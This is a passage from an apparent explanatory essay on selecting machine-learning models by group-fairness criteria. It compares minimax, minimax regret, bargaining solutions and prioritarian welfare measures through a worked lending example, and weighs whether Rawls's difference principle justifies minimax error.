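Liang and colleagues take no position on whether a smaller gap is valuable in itself. Their fairness-accuracy frontier includes every option that some designer might prefer, whether that designer cares about total errors, the worst-served group or the gap. One model beats another on their test only if both groups' error rates and the gap are no higher, and at least one of the three is lower.

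M4 is the only model with no gap, so no other single model, including M3, beats it on this test, and it is on the frontier. If the lender can use only single models, M5 is on the frontier too, because M2's gap is one point wider than M5's. But Liang and colleagues allow random choices between models, and the mix of M2 and M3 described earlier has the same gap as M5 and lower error rates for both groups, so M5 is no longer on the frontier. M4 is still on it, because any mix that sometimes uses another model has a gap.

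This frontier coincides with the Pareto front when the inputs are group-balanced, meaning that each group has the lower error rate under its own best model. The lender's inputs are group-skewed, because group A has the lower rate even under M3, group B's best model. (M4 is equally good for group B, but Liang and colleagues break such ties in favour of the other group.)

Liang and colleagues prove that when inputs are group-skewed, their frontier continues past the disadvantaged group's best model to the point with the smallest gap. Along this extra stretch, the better-served group's error rises faster than the other group's. In the lender's case, this stretch consists of models that mix M3 and M4 in different proportions, and it ends at M4. If group A already had the higher error rate under group B's best model, going further would widen the gap, so no designer would want to.

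When inputs are group-skewed, equalizing error rates can mean making them much higher for both groups. In a numerical example from Liang and colleagues, each possible outcome is equally common in both groups, and a yes-or-no score matches the outcome for 75% of one group and about 67% of the other. Following the score is the best rule for both groups and gives error rates of 25% and about 33%. Without using group membership, the designer can equalize these rates only by raising both to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. This outcome is also on their frontier, because no other achievable pair of error rates has so small a gap.

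Some people seem to have preferences like this. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of participants sometimes chose a more equal division that left everyone with less. They also suggest that excluding test scores from university admissions may be a real example of moving along the extra stretch. The scores help predict grades in every relevant group, but more accurately in some than in others, so ignoring them can narrow the gap between groups while making predictions worse for all of them.

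New inputs can remove the reason to consider such choices. Suppose that better information about group B gives the lender an extra model, with error rates of 18% for group A and 14% for group B. Each group now has a lower error rate than the other under its own best model, so the inputs are group-balanced. Applying the new model to three-quarters of applicants and M2 to the rest gives both groups an error rate of 16.5%, which is 3.5 points lower than their equal rates under M4.

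## Other ways to choose a point on the front

The minimax rule picks M3 over M2. Per 1,000 applicants, this choice adds 40 errors in group A and prevents 8 in group B, or five new errors for each one prevented. The rule would still pick M3 if group A had 80,000 members and group B had 200, although the change from M2 would then add 4,000 errors to prevent 8.

Average-error training, which picks M1, also involves a value judgment. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that any objective based on an unweighted average implies a position on how benefits should be distributed. A designer who wants neither extreme can relax the minimax rule by setting a ceiling on group error, or use one of several rules that balance the groups in other ways.

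### When one group dictates the choice

M3 is group B's best model, with a 20% error rate, so the minimax rule would still pick M3 if group A's error rate under it were anything up to 20%. In general, if a group's lowest possible risk is higher than every other group's risk under the same model, the minimax rule picks that model and the other groups don't affect the choice. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) derive this condition for linear regression in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*.

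Minimax selection is hard to defend when a group's high risk comes from noise that no model can remove. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a model has to guess a number and the loss is the squared error. The number is always 0.1 in the first group, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The model can choose between only two values for its guess.

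| Guess | Loss, first group | Loss, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The minimax rule picks 0.6, which lowers the second group's loss by 0.03 but makes the first group's six times as large. Almost all of the second group's loss is unavoidable, because no guess could bring it below 0.25.

### Minimax regret

One remedy is to subtract the unavoidable part. A group's regret is the difference between its risk under the chosen model and the lowest risk it could have had:

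regret of g = R_g(h) − (lowest R_g of any model in the class)

Minimax regret picks the model whose highest group regret is lowest. In the guessing example it picks 0.3, where the highest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 at 0.6. The lender would pick M2, whose error is 2 points above the minimum for group A and 4 points above the minimum for group B. The highest regret is 10 points for M1 and 7 for M3.

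In linear regression, each group's best model is a list of coefficients, which we can picture as a point in space. Mo and colleagues show that if the features vary in the same way in every group, the minimax-regret model is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid of a fixed shape that contains all the points. The choice therefore depends on more than one group unless all the groups have the same best model.

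Minimax regret has its own bad cases. Here is another example from Agarwal and Zhang, converted to error rates:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Highest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% | 60 |
| Second | 50% | 90% | 50 |
| Third | 50.1% | 40% | 50.1 |

Minimax regret picks the second model, which lowers group 1's error by a tenth of a point compared with the third model but raises group 2's by fifty points. The ordinary minimax rule picks the third, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret goes wrong because of the first model, which nobody would deploy but which sets group 1's lowest possible error at zero, so the other two look almost equally bad for that group. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice if a group's best model has low risk because it overfits.

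### Gains over a baseline

Two other rules compare how much each group gains over a baseline. Suppose the lender's baseline is to approve everyone, and 40% of each group would default, so the baseline error rate is 40% in both groups. The most any model can lower the error rate is 30 points for group A and 20 for group B.

Relative improvement is the share of this possible gain that a model delivers:

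relative improvement of g = (baseline risk − R_g(h)) ÷ (baseline risk − lowest possible R_g)

The maximin version, which Han and colleagues propose, picks the model with the largest relative improvement for the group that improves least. Another method picks the model with the highest Nash product, which is the product of the groups' gains.

| Model | Highest regret (points) | Relative improvement, A | Relative improvement, B | Product of gains |
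|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 30 × 10 = 300 |
| M2 | 4 | 93% | 80% | 28 × 16 = 448 |
| M3 | 7 | 77% | 100% | 23 × 20 = 460 |
| M4 | 10 | 67% | 100% | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| M5 | 6 | 83% | 70% | 25 × 14 = 350 |

Maximin relative improvement picks M2, and the Nash product narrowly picks M3. Moving from M2 to M3 reduces group A's gain by 18% and increases group B's by 25%, and the relative change in the product depends only on these percentages.

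With mixed models, each rule selects a different point. Minimax regret applies M3 to two-ninths of applicants and M2 to the rest, which leaves each group 3.1 points above its minimum. Maximin relative improvement applies M3 to four-elevenths, which gives each group 87% of its possible gain. The Nash product applies M3 to four-fifths, and the minimax rule applies it to everyone.

A designer can also apply the Nash idea to individuals. *Fair for All* (2020) studies a classifier based on proportional fairness, which maximises the product of everyone's chance of a correct prediction. For any set of people that some model in the class classifies perfectly, this classifier's accuracy is at least their share of the population. The guarantee requires no group labels, but it is weak for small groups. In the earlier example, one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in two groups but in opposite directions.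 If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the classifier uses the majority's model 80% of the time, so it is right for 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Minimising average error would give 100% and 0%, and minimax would give 50% each.

### Groups as parties to a bargain

Han and colleagues treat choosing a model as a bargaining problem. The groups are the players, and each wants the lowest risk for itself. If they fail to agree, everyone gets the baseline, which is the disagreement point. The ideal point is the utopia point, where each player gets the best result it could hope for. In the lender's case, the disagreement point is (40%, 40%) and the ideal point is (10%, 20%).

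Most of the rules above then match solutions economists had already studied. Maximin relative improvement is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975, and minimax regret is the equal-loss solution of 1988. Maximising the smallest gain in points is the egalitarian solution. This last rule ranks models exactly as minimax does, because the lender's baseline is the same for both groups.

Bargaining theorists compare solutions by the axioms they satisfy. Three of these separate the rules:

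- Scale invariance: measuring one group's risk in different units does not change the choice.
- Individual monotonicity: adding models to the class never raises a group's risk, as long as the baseline and the other group's lowest possible risk stay the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing models that the rule did not pick does not change the choice, as long as the baseline stays the same.

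The table applies to two groups and a front without jumps.

| Rule | Scale invariance | Individual monotonicity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin relative improvement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest minimum gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | No |

Two entries differ from Han and colleagues' own comparison. They list the largest-minimum-gain rule as violating independence, but the best model is still the best after other models are removed. They also say that minimax regret lacks individual monotonicity, but it has this property when there are two groups and a front without jumps. In that case, the two groups' regrets are equal at the chosen model. Adding models without changing group B's lowest risk can only increase group A's regret at that model. Any model with a higher risk for A would therefore have a higher maximum regret than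 the old choice, which is still available, so the rule wouldn't select it.

With two groups, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is Pareto optimal, scale invariant, individually monotonic and independent of how the groups are labelled. With three or more groups, no rule has all four properties. In that case, Han and colleagues apply leximin to the relative improvements, because leximin satisfies a weaker form of monotonicity.

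*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) treats monotonicity as the main reason to prefer this solution to Nash's. Suppose the baseline error rate is 40% in both groups. Each group's own best model gives it 20% and leaves the other at 40%, and a compromise model gives both 25%. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two groups' error reductions, so it selects the compromise (15 × 15 = 225). The designer then adds a model with error rates of 20% for A and 26% for B. The Nash rule now selects the new model (20 × 14 = 280), and B's error rate rises from 25% to 26%. Applying the new model to 80% of people and B's best model to the rest would have helped both groups, with error rates of 24% for A and 24.8% for B.

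Relative improvement avoids this problem but can depend on models that nobody uses. Suppose the lender develops a model with error rates of 35% for A and 10% for B. Group B's possible gain rises from 20 points to 30, so M2 now achieves only 53% of it and M3 67%. The lender switches from M2 to M3 because of a model it rejects. This may be reasonable, since the new model shows that group B's errors are more avoidable than they had seemed. But the second example from Agarwal and Zhang shows that the same kind of dependence can lead to very bad choices.

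Unlike minimax regret, the relative-improvement rule also guarantees that no group ends up worse off than under the baseline, as long as the baseline is in the model class. The baseline has a relative improvement of zero for every group, so the chosen model's lowest relative improvement can't be negative.

### Incomes in fifty states

Han and colleagues searched 2018 US census survey data for cases where this guarantee matters. They predicted the incomes of full-time workers with linear models, using a baseline that predicts the same average log income for everyone.

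In North Dakota, with age as the only feature, the possible gain was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret produced relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers. The paper's own rule produced 57% for both groups.

Suppose that using age in the model could gain non-white workers up to 10 units and white workers up to 1 unit. Minimax regret leaves each group about 1.8 units short of its best. Non-white workers still get 82% of their possible gain, but white workers end up about 0.8 units worse off than if the model had ignored age.

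Two other cases had the same pattern. When education was the only feature in North Dakota, minimax regret gave women 58% of their possible gain and left men 28% below the baseline. In Hawaii, with age as the feature, white workers got 78% of their possible gain and non-white workers got 24%.

The researchers then compared the groups' possible gains in 400 configurations, one for each combination of 50 states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex or by race) and four single features. The gains were within a factor of 1.25 of each other in only 27% of configurations, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. The largest differences were between racial groups. When the feature was whether a worker was the head of the household, the gains differed by more than a factor of two in 43 of the 50 states.

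These figures show that unequal possible gains are common, not that minimax regret often leaves a group below the baseline. Han and colleagues chose the three states they report in detail because the differences there were pronounced. Using all four features together narrowed the differences. In California the ratio between the racial groups' gains fell from 2.14 with age alone to 1.14, and in North Dakota from about ten to about three.

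### Problems with relative improvement

In North Dakota, when we switch from minimax regret to relative improvement, white workers gain about 1.3 units and non-white workers lose 2.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a unit means the same thing in both groups. Scale invariance assumes that we can't compare units across groups. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) calls the corresponding assumption about people's well-being a strong one, and it seems even stronger for error rates, because a wrongly refused loan is the same kind of event in both groups. A refusal may hurt one group more than another, but a designer who knows this could include the difference in the loss function instead of discarding the scale.

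Percentages of a small possible gain can also distort the choice. Suppose the lender has a third group, C, with a baseline error rate of 40% and a lowest possible rate of 38%. Compare two models, leaving group B aside:

| Model | Error rate, A | Error rate, C | Relative improvement, A | Relative improvement, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 39% | 93% | 50% |
| Second | 20% | 38.5% | 67% | 75% |

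Maximin relative improvement picks the second model, which raises group A's error rate by eight points to lower group C's by half a point. Critics find the same fault in minimax. Minimax regret would pick the first model.

A high relative improvement can also leave a very high error rate. A model that delivers 90% of the possible gain for group C is still wrong for 38.2% of the group. If C's outcomes are truly unpredictable, nobody could do much better. But if the lender has collected poor data about the group, the rule treats the result of the lender's neglect as a fixed limit on how accurate a model can be for C. Minimax regret has the same weakness because both rules measure a model against the best one available, whereas the ordinary minimax rule uses the error rate itself.

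The choice of baseline matters too:

| Baseline error rates (A, B) | Choice under maximin relative improvement |
|---|---|
| 40%, 30% | M3 |
| 40%, 40% | M2 |
| 15%, 50% | M1 |

In the last row, the lender's old system served group A well and was no better than a coin toss for group B. The rule picks M1 because it delivers two-thirds of B's large possible gain, while M2 delivers only 60% of A's small one. The worse the lender treated group B in the past, the less the rule does for it now. The Nash product and the largest-minimum-gain rule also pick M1 in this case, so the objection applies to all three rules that use a disagreement point.

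Han and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the baseline, and argue that changing the baseline defines a different bargaining problem. They recommend a trivial prediction made without features as the baseline, and advise against a model that already embodies a compromise between groups. That advice would rule out many existing systems, though they allow a deployed model with fewer features if it has a clear interpretation. A trivial baseline removes group A's advantage from past favourable treatment, but it also makes a group's fair share depend on how well a constant prediction happens to work for that group, which still needs a justification.

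Limited data makes relative improvement harder to estimate as well. The error bound in Han and colleagues' convergence theorem is inversely proportional to the smallest possible gain of any group, so the rule is least reliable for groups like C, whose percentages are also the most sensitive to small changes.

### Priority without absolute priority

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a smaller one to worse-off people. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) places this view between minimising average risk and minimising worst-group risk.

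Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives a formal version that needs neither a baseline nor a utopia point. It ranks models by a measure of overall harm, which Cousins calls malfare. For the lender, this is

(0.8 × R_A^q + 0.2 × R_B^q)^(1/q)

where q is at least 1. When q is 1, the formula gives the average error. As q grows, the highest group risk counts for more, and in the limit only that risk matters.

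| q | Model chosen |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.3 | M1 |
| Between about 1.3 and 5 | M2 |
| Above about 5 | M3 |

The value of q determines how much extra weight the worse-off group gets. Under M2, group B's error rate is twice group A's. If q is 2, a small reduction in risk counts twice as much per person in group B as in group A. If q is 5, it counts sixteen times as much. Raising a group's risk always raises the total, so no finite q selects M4 over M3, and the levelling-down objection does not apply.

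Cousins derives the formula from axioms. For example, a group whose risk is the same under two models should not affect which model ranks higher, and making the groups' risks more equal without changing their average should not count as worse. Together with some technical conditions, the axioms leave only this family of formulas. They do not determine q, so the designer still has to decide how many errors in group A are worth accepting to prevent one in group B. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) likewise describes choosing a formula as directly stating how to trade groups off at different levels of risk. Minimax gives the worse-off group absolute priority, while average-error training gives it none.

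The choice also depends on whether the designer applies the formula to errors or to successes, which Cousins shows are generally not equivalent. M2's error rates of 12% and 24% differ by a factor of two, but its accuracies of 88% and 76% are fairly close. Maximising the geometric mean of the accuracies, weighted by group size, narrowly selects M1 (85.6% against 85.5% for M2), even though a geometric mean gives extra weight to the group with lower accuracy.

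Prioritarian weighting can also apply to individuals. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) applies similar axioms to the benefit each person receives from a model's decisions, which lead to a sum with one term per person. If every correct decision is equally good and every error is equally bad, that sum depends only on the total number of errors. The lender would then choose M1 however much priority it gave to the worse off, because M1 makes 140 errors and M2 makes 144. Giving priority to group B therefore requires a reason to care about group averages, or evidence that an error harms someone in group B more than someone in group A.

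## Does Rawls's theory of justice support minimax error?

Researchers often call the minimax rule Rawlsian, after the American philosopher John Rawls. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, lists minimax methods under the heading "Rawlsian Fairness", and *M²FGB* cites Rawls in support of minimising the highest group loss. The argument behind the label runs roughly as follows:

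1. Choosing a model distributes a good among groups of people.
2. That good is accurate prediction, so the group with the highest error rate is the worst off.
3. Justice requires making the worst-off as well off as possible.
4. Therefore, the designer should choose the model with the lowest worst-group error.

If the argument works, justice requires the lender to use M3.

### The difference principle and the original position

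In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) looks for principles to govern the basic structure of society, meaning its major institutions, such as the constitution, the legal system and the economy. He asks which principles "free and rational persons" would accept if they chose from a position of equality. In this original position, people choose behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own class, race, sex and talents, so they can't design the principles to suit themselves.

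Rawls argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities are "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". This last condition is the difference principle. It would allow surgeons to earn more than others if their higher pay improved medical care for the worst-off. Liberty takes priority over fair opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle.

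The difference principle covers what Rawls calls primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever their plans in life. Among the permitted arrangements, it favours the one whose worst-off members have the most. Economists call this rule maximin, and minimax error applies the same idea to errors. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also holds that larger gains for many people can't justify "the sacrifices imposed on a few". This is an obvious objection to M1, which makes fewer errors than M2 overall only because it makes more in the smaller group.

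### Barsotti and Koçer's case for minimax

Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, give a detailed Rawlsian argument for the rule. They argue that nobody behind the veil of ignorance knows whether they will have some trait that makes a model unreliable for them, so everyone would want to limit the largest errors. They say that in prediction, maximising the lowest utility "is equivalent to" minimising the highest error. They also think the designer doesn't need to know anyone's protected attributes, because the people with the largest errors are likely to be the vulnerable ones.

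Barsotti and Koçer illustrate this with ten past borrowers, five from each of two ethnic groups. Four borrowers in the second group defaulted. The fifth, who is disabled, repaid, but a linear model predicts a 47.5% chance of default, above the 40% cut-off for refusal. The model approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Raising the second group's approval rate to 80% of the first group's would mean approving at least three people who defaulted. Doubling the fifth borrower's weight in training instead lowers that borrower's predicted chance of default to 31.1%, and the model then classifies all ten people correctly.

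However, the prediction errors of seven other borrowers rise, though not by enough to change any decision, and the sum of all ten errors rises from 1.43 to about 1.56. This trade-off was avoidable and came from the training method, because a model of the same form can predict all ten outcomes exactly by scoring 1 for living in a suburb, subtracting 1 for having had an education loan, and treating negative scores as zero.

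Their formal definition also differs from the minimax rule. They define a model as fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. That is close to a parity criterion, so it favours M4, which has equal error rates, over M3, the lender's minimax choice.

### Does the difference principle apply to a single model?

Rawls proposed the difference principle for society's basic structure, which includes its constitution and economic system but not a lender's model. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) uses this restriction to question whether fairness and algorithms are compatible. Rawls also ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle. A hiring model that screens out qualified people of one race violates fair equality of opportunity, and a low worst-group error can't make up for that.

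The boundary of the basic structure is open to debate. Legal scholars disagree about whether Rawls's principles should govern private law (Freeman 2024, *A Response*). David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana argue that they should apply to property, contracts and torts, and Freeman has argued similarly, with modest differences. If contract law is covered, the rules for credit scoring might be as well. A score that nearly every lender uses, or a system that sets welfare benefits for a whole country, would be a stronger candidate than one bank's model. Even then, Rawls's principle would apply to the combined effect of that system and other institutions on people's lives, so it would not directly require minimax error within the system.

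### Choosing a model behind the veil

A designer could set aside Rawls's principle and use only his thought experiment. Suppose a future applicant has to choose a model without knowing which group they will belong to. Their choice depends on how they treat the probabilities:

| How the applicant judges a model | M1 | M2 | M3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being any of the 1,000 applicants | 14.0% | 14.4% | 17.6% | M1 |
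| Equal chance of being in either group | 20.0% | 18.0% | 18.5% | M2 |
| Error rate in the worst-served group | 30.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% | M3 |

The economist John Harsanyi, who used a similar thought experiment before Rawls did, argued for assuming an equal chance of being in anyone's position. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash. Maximin favours the New York job however unlikely a crash is.

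Rawls agreed that maximin is not a good rule for most choices under uncertainty. He thought it suited the original position because people there can't estimate the probabilities, don't much need more than the minimum they can secure, and could face terrible outcomes under other principles. A lender, by contrast, can measure error rates and group sizes, and it can replace a bad model next year. Screening for a fatal disease is closer to Rawls's case because a missed diagnosis may be irreversible, but a hospital still has some idea of the probabilities.

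Philosophers also disagree about whether people in the original position would choose the difference principle. Gustafsson argues that they would not. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his argument begs the question in favour of utilitarianism because it assumes that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group.

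Rawls had other reasons for maximin that don't depend on attitudes to risk. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". One of his reasons is reciprocity, the idea that cooperation should benefit everyone. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measures these benefits from an equal division because the current distribution may already be unjust. M4 is the equal division among the lender's models. Moving from M4 to M3 helps group A and does nothing for group B, so a strict demand that everyone benefit would not justify M3. The extra model described earlier, with error rates of 18% and 14%, would meet that demand because both groups do better than under M4.

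### Errors and welfare

As Baumann points out, Rawls's maximin concerns benefits, whereas the minimax rule concerns error rates. They lead to the same choice if we can write each group's average welfare as

U_g = b − c × R_g

where b is welfare with no errors, c is the harm per percentage point of error, and both numbers are the same for every group. This is a strong assumption. A false alarm in cancer screening may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer may be fatal. Even a correct prediction is not always a benefit. If a lender correctly refuses everyone in a group, the group has an error rate of zero and no loans.

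In the earlier example, where an unaffordable loan counts six times as much as a wrongful refusal, M2's errors in group B add up to a loss of 148. If M3's 40 errors are 30 unaffordable loans and 10 wrongful refusals, its loss is 190, so the minimax choice does group B more harm than M2.

Buijsman's Rawlsian response in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) is to identify the most vulnerable group and use the fairness measure that affects it most. For lending, he focuses on false positives, meaning loans that people can't repay, because equalising loan approvals can leave a disadvantaged group with more costly defaults. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) adds that equalising false positive rates is very likely to also maximise the vulnerable group's welfare. That is doubtful, because the rates can be equal but high, or equal at zero only because the lender refuses everyone.

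A designer could instead choose a loss that reflects the harm of each kind of error, then minimise the highest group loss. This answers much of the objection, but the designer has to judge the harms in each setting. Barsotti and Koçer had hoped the minimax rule would avoid such context-dependent choices.

### Records that reflect discrimination

A harm-based loss still depends on accurate records, and Martinez and colleagues assume the records are accurate. Suppose an employer trains a model on managers' ratings. In a group of 100 employees, 50 do good work, but biased managers rate 10 of those 50 as poor. A model that reproduces the ratings has a measured error rate of zero but is wrong about 10% of the group. A model that judges everyone correctly has a measured error rate of 10%. If this group determines the worst-group error, the minimax rule selects the biased model.

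Minimax training can even make the bias worse. If the group has the highest measured error, the algorithm gives its records more weight, so the model may learn the managers' prejudice more closely. Changing the group weights can't solve the problem on its own, because the training objective still measures errors against the same ratings. The employer could instead use a better measure of performance, such as work output.

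### The worst-served group may not be disadvantaged

The group with the highest error rate may be better off in other ways. On the Adult income data, men have the highest error rate, so minimax training favours them.

Suppose the lender's group A is much poorer than group B. With no errors, group A's average welfare would be 50 and group B's would be 80, and each percentage point of error lowers a group's average by one unit.

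| Model | Welfare, A | Welfare, B |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 40 | 50 |
| M2 | 38 | 56 |
| M3 | 33 | 60 |
| M4 | 30 | 60 |
| M5 | 35 | 54 |

Maximin welfare selects M1, because group A is the worse-off group under every model and M1 gives it the highest welfare. Minimax error selects M3, which lowers group A's welfare by seven units compared with M1.

A designer could allow for this by measuring welfare from all sources, or by giving extra weight to socially disadvantaged groups. Either approach is closer to Rawls than comparing error rates, but the designer has to decide which groups are disadvantaged and by how much. One could also reply that a lender is responsible only for the harm its own model causes. That is a reasonable account of a lender's duties, but it leaves out Rawls's concern with people's prospects as a whole.

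### Groups and individuals

Most theories of distributive justice concern individuals, but the minimax rule compares the average errors of groups. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes this approach as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. The rule uses only each group's average error, however unevenly the errors fall on its members.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, object that the rule can fail to help the worst-off people if they belong to a group that does well on average. Suppose nine members of one group have a welfare of 100 and the tenth has zero, while everyone in another group has 50. The averages are 90 and 50, so the rule gives priority to the second group. Hertweck and colleagues add that Martinez and colleagues give no moral justification for applying maximin to group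 averages.

Rawls's theory partly supports minimax error, because his least advantaged are also a group. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that he illustrates the difference principle with the average expectations of social classes. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) also notes that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a group larger than the very worst-off. But his classes group people with similar prospects, whereas racial groups and sexes include both rich and poor people.

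Hertweck and colleagues propose checking individuals and groups separately. A designer who accepts maximin would first measure the average welfare of the worst-off 5% of the whole population. The designer would then check whether each group's members are equally likely to be in that 5%, or whether the worst-off 5% within each group are equally well off. The authors compare two ways of distributing the same six hourly wages:

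| Distribution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | €10, €30, €50 | €20, €40, €60 |
| Second | €40, €50, €60 | €10, €20, €30 |

If the groups have similar talents and motivation, the second distribution suggests that group B lacks equal opportunities. Individual maximin ranks the two distributions equally, because the lowest wage is €10 in both. Leximin does too, because the six wages are the same. Comparing group averages favours the first distribution, where the lower average is €30 instead of €20. Group averages can therefore reveal an injustice that individual maximin misses, although they can also hide the people who are worst off.

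### Fair systems can combine badly

The same person may need a loan, apply for a job and visit a hospital, and a different model may affect each decision. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that meeting the difference principle in every separate decision does not guarantee meeting it overall.

Suppose a committee awards scholarships to two students, Dana and Eli, in two rounds. It accepts an unequal division only if that raises the smaller award.

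| Round | Equal division (Dana, Eli) | Unequal division (Dana, Eli) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2 | 2, 5 |
| Second | 2, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Total | 4, 4 | 8, 7 |

In each round, the smaller award is 2 under both options, so the committee chooses the equal division. Dana and Eli end up with 4 each, when they could have had 8 and 7.

This example depends on how the committee breaks ties. Leximin would choose the unequal division in both rounds and avoid the problem. But the problem can also arise without ties, as in this case of two systems that affect the same people:

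| System | Model | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | First | 20% | 20% |
| Lending | Second | 5% | 22% |
| Hiring | First | 20% | 20% |
| Hiring | Second | 22% | 5% |

Minimax selects the first model in both systems, so someone who goes through both can expect 0.40 errors. With the second model in both, members of either group could expect 0.27. If an error does the same harm in each system, applying minimax to each system separately leaves everyone worse off on average.

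The conflict disappears if the same group has the highest error rate under every available model in every system. Minimax then picks the model with the lowest error rate for that group in each system, which also minimizes the group's total error across systems. Applying minimax separately in each system is therefore easiest to defend when the same group does worst in all of them.

Paseau and Saunders (2015) make the broader point in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two distributions can each be fair alone but unfair together, and that the unfairness of two distributions can cancel out. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may reduce inequality more effectively.

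### Can equality and efficiency justify maximin?

Some philosophers defend maximin without the original position, as a way to combine equality with efficiency. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, examines a proof of this kind by Tungodden and Vallentyne. Applied to group error rates, its main conditions are:

- Pareto: a model that dominates another is better.
- Weak egalitarianism: if neither model dominates the other, even after we swap error rates between groups, the more equal model is better.
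- Perfect equality: a model with equal error rates is more equal than one with unequal rates.
- Consistency: if one model is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

The ranking also has to cover every conceivable list of error rates, whether or not a real model achieves it.

These conditions imply that M3 is better than M1. M3 is better than an imaginary model with a 25% error rate in both groups, because M3 dominates it. The imaginary model is better than M1, because neither dominates the other and the imaginary model has equal rates. By consistency, M3 is better than M1. The same method works for any two models with different worst-group errors, using an imaginary model whose equal error rate lies between those two errors.

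Weak egalitarianism ranks 250 errors per 1,000 applicants above M1's 140 because the error rate is the same in both groups. It would even favour a 29.9% error rate in both groups over M1's 10% and 30%. Someone who rejects minimax because it gives too little weight to group A will probably reject weak egalitarianism for the same reason.

Barrett argues that the conditions are also inconsistent with any reasonable measure of equality. In one distribution, four people have welfare levels of 8, 10, 10 and 10. In another, they have levels of 9, 9, 99 and 999. The first is more equal, and neither dominates the other even if people swap places, so weak egalitarianism favours the first. Maximin favours the second, because its lowest level is 9 rather than 8. But the proof showed that the conditions imply maximin, so the conditions contradict each other. Barrett finds the same problem in every other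 existing proof of maximin from equality and efficiency.

The conflict can also arise with three groups, as in the earlier example where minimax picked one model and the smallest-gap rule picked the other.

Barrett's conflict can't arise with only two groups. If one model has a lower worst-group error than another and neither dominates, even if we swap one model's two error rates, then both of its rates lie between the other model's two rates. For example, M3's rates of 17% and 20% lie between M1's 10% and 30%. The model that minimax prefers is therefore also the more equal one. Barrett's objection doesn't defeat the proof while the lender compares only groups A and B, but it does once the lender divides them further, for example by age.

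Barrett does not rule out a defence of maximin based on priority for the worse off instead of equality. That defence would have to explain why the priority should be absolute.
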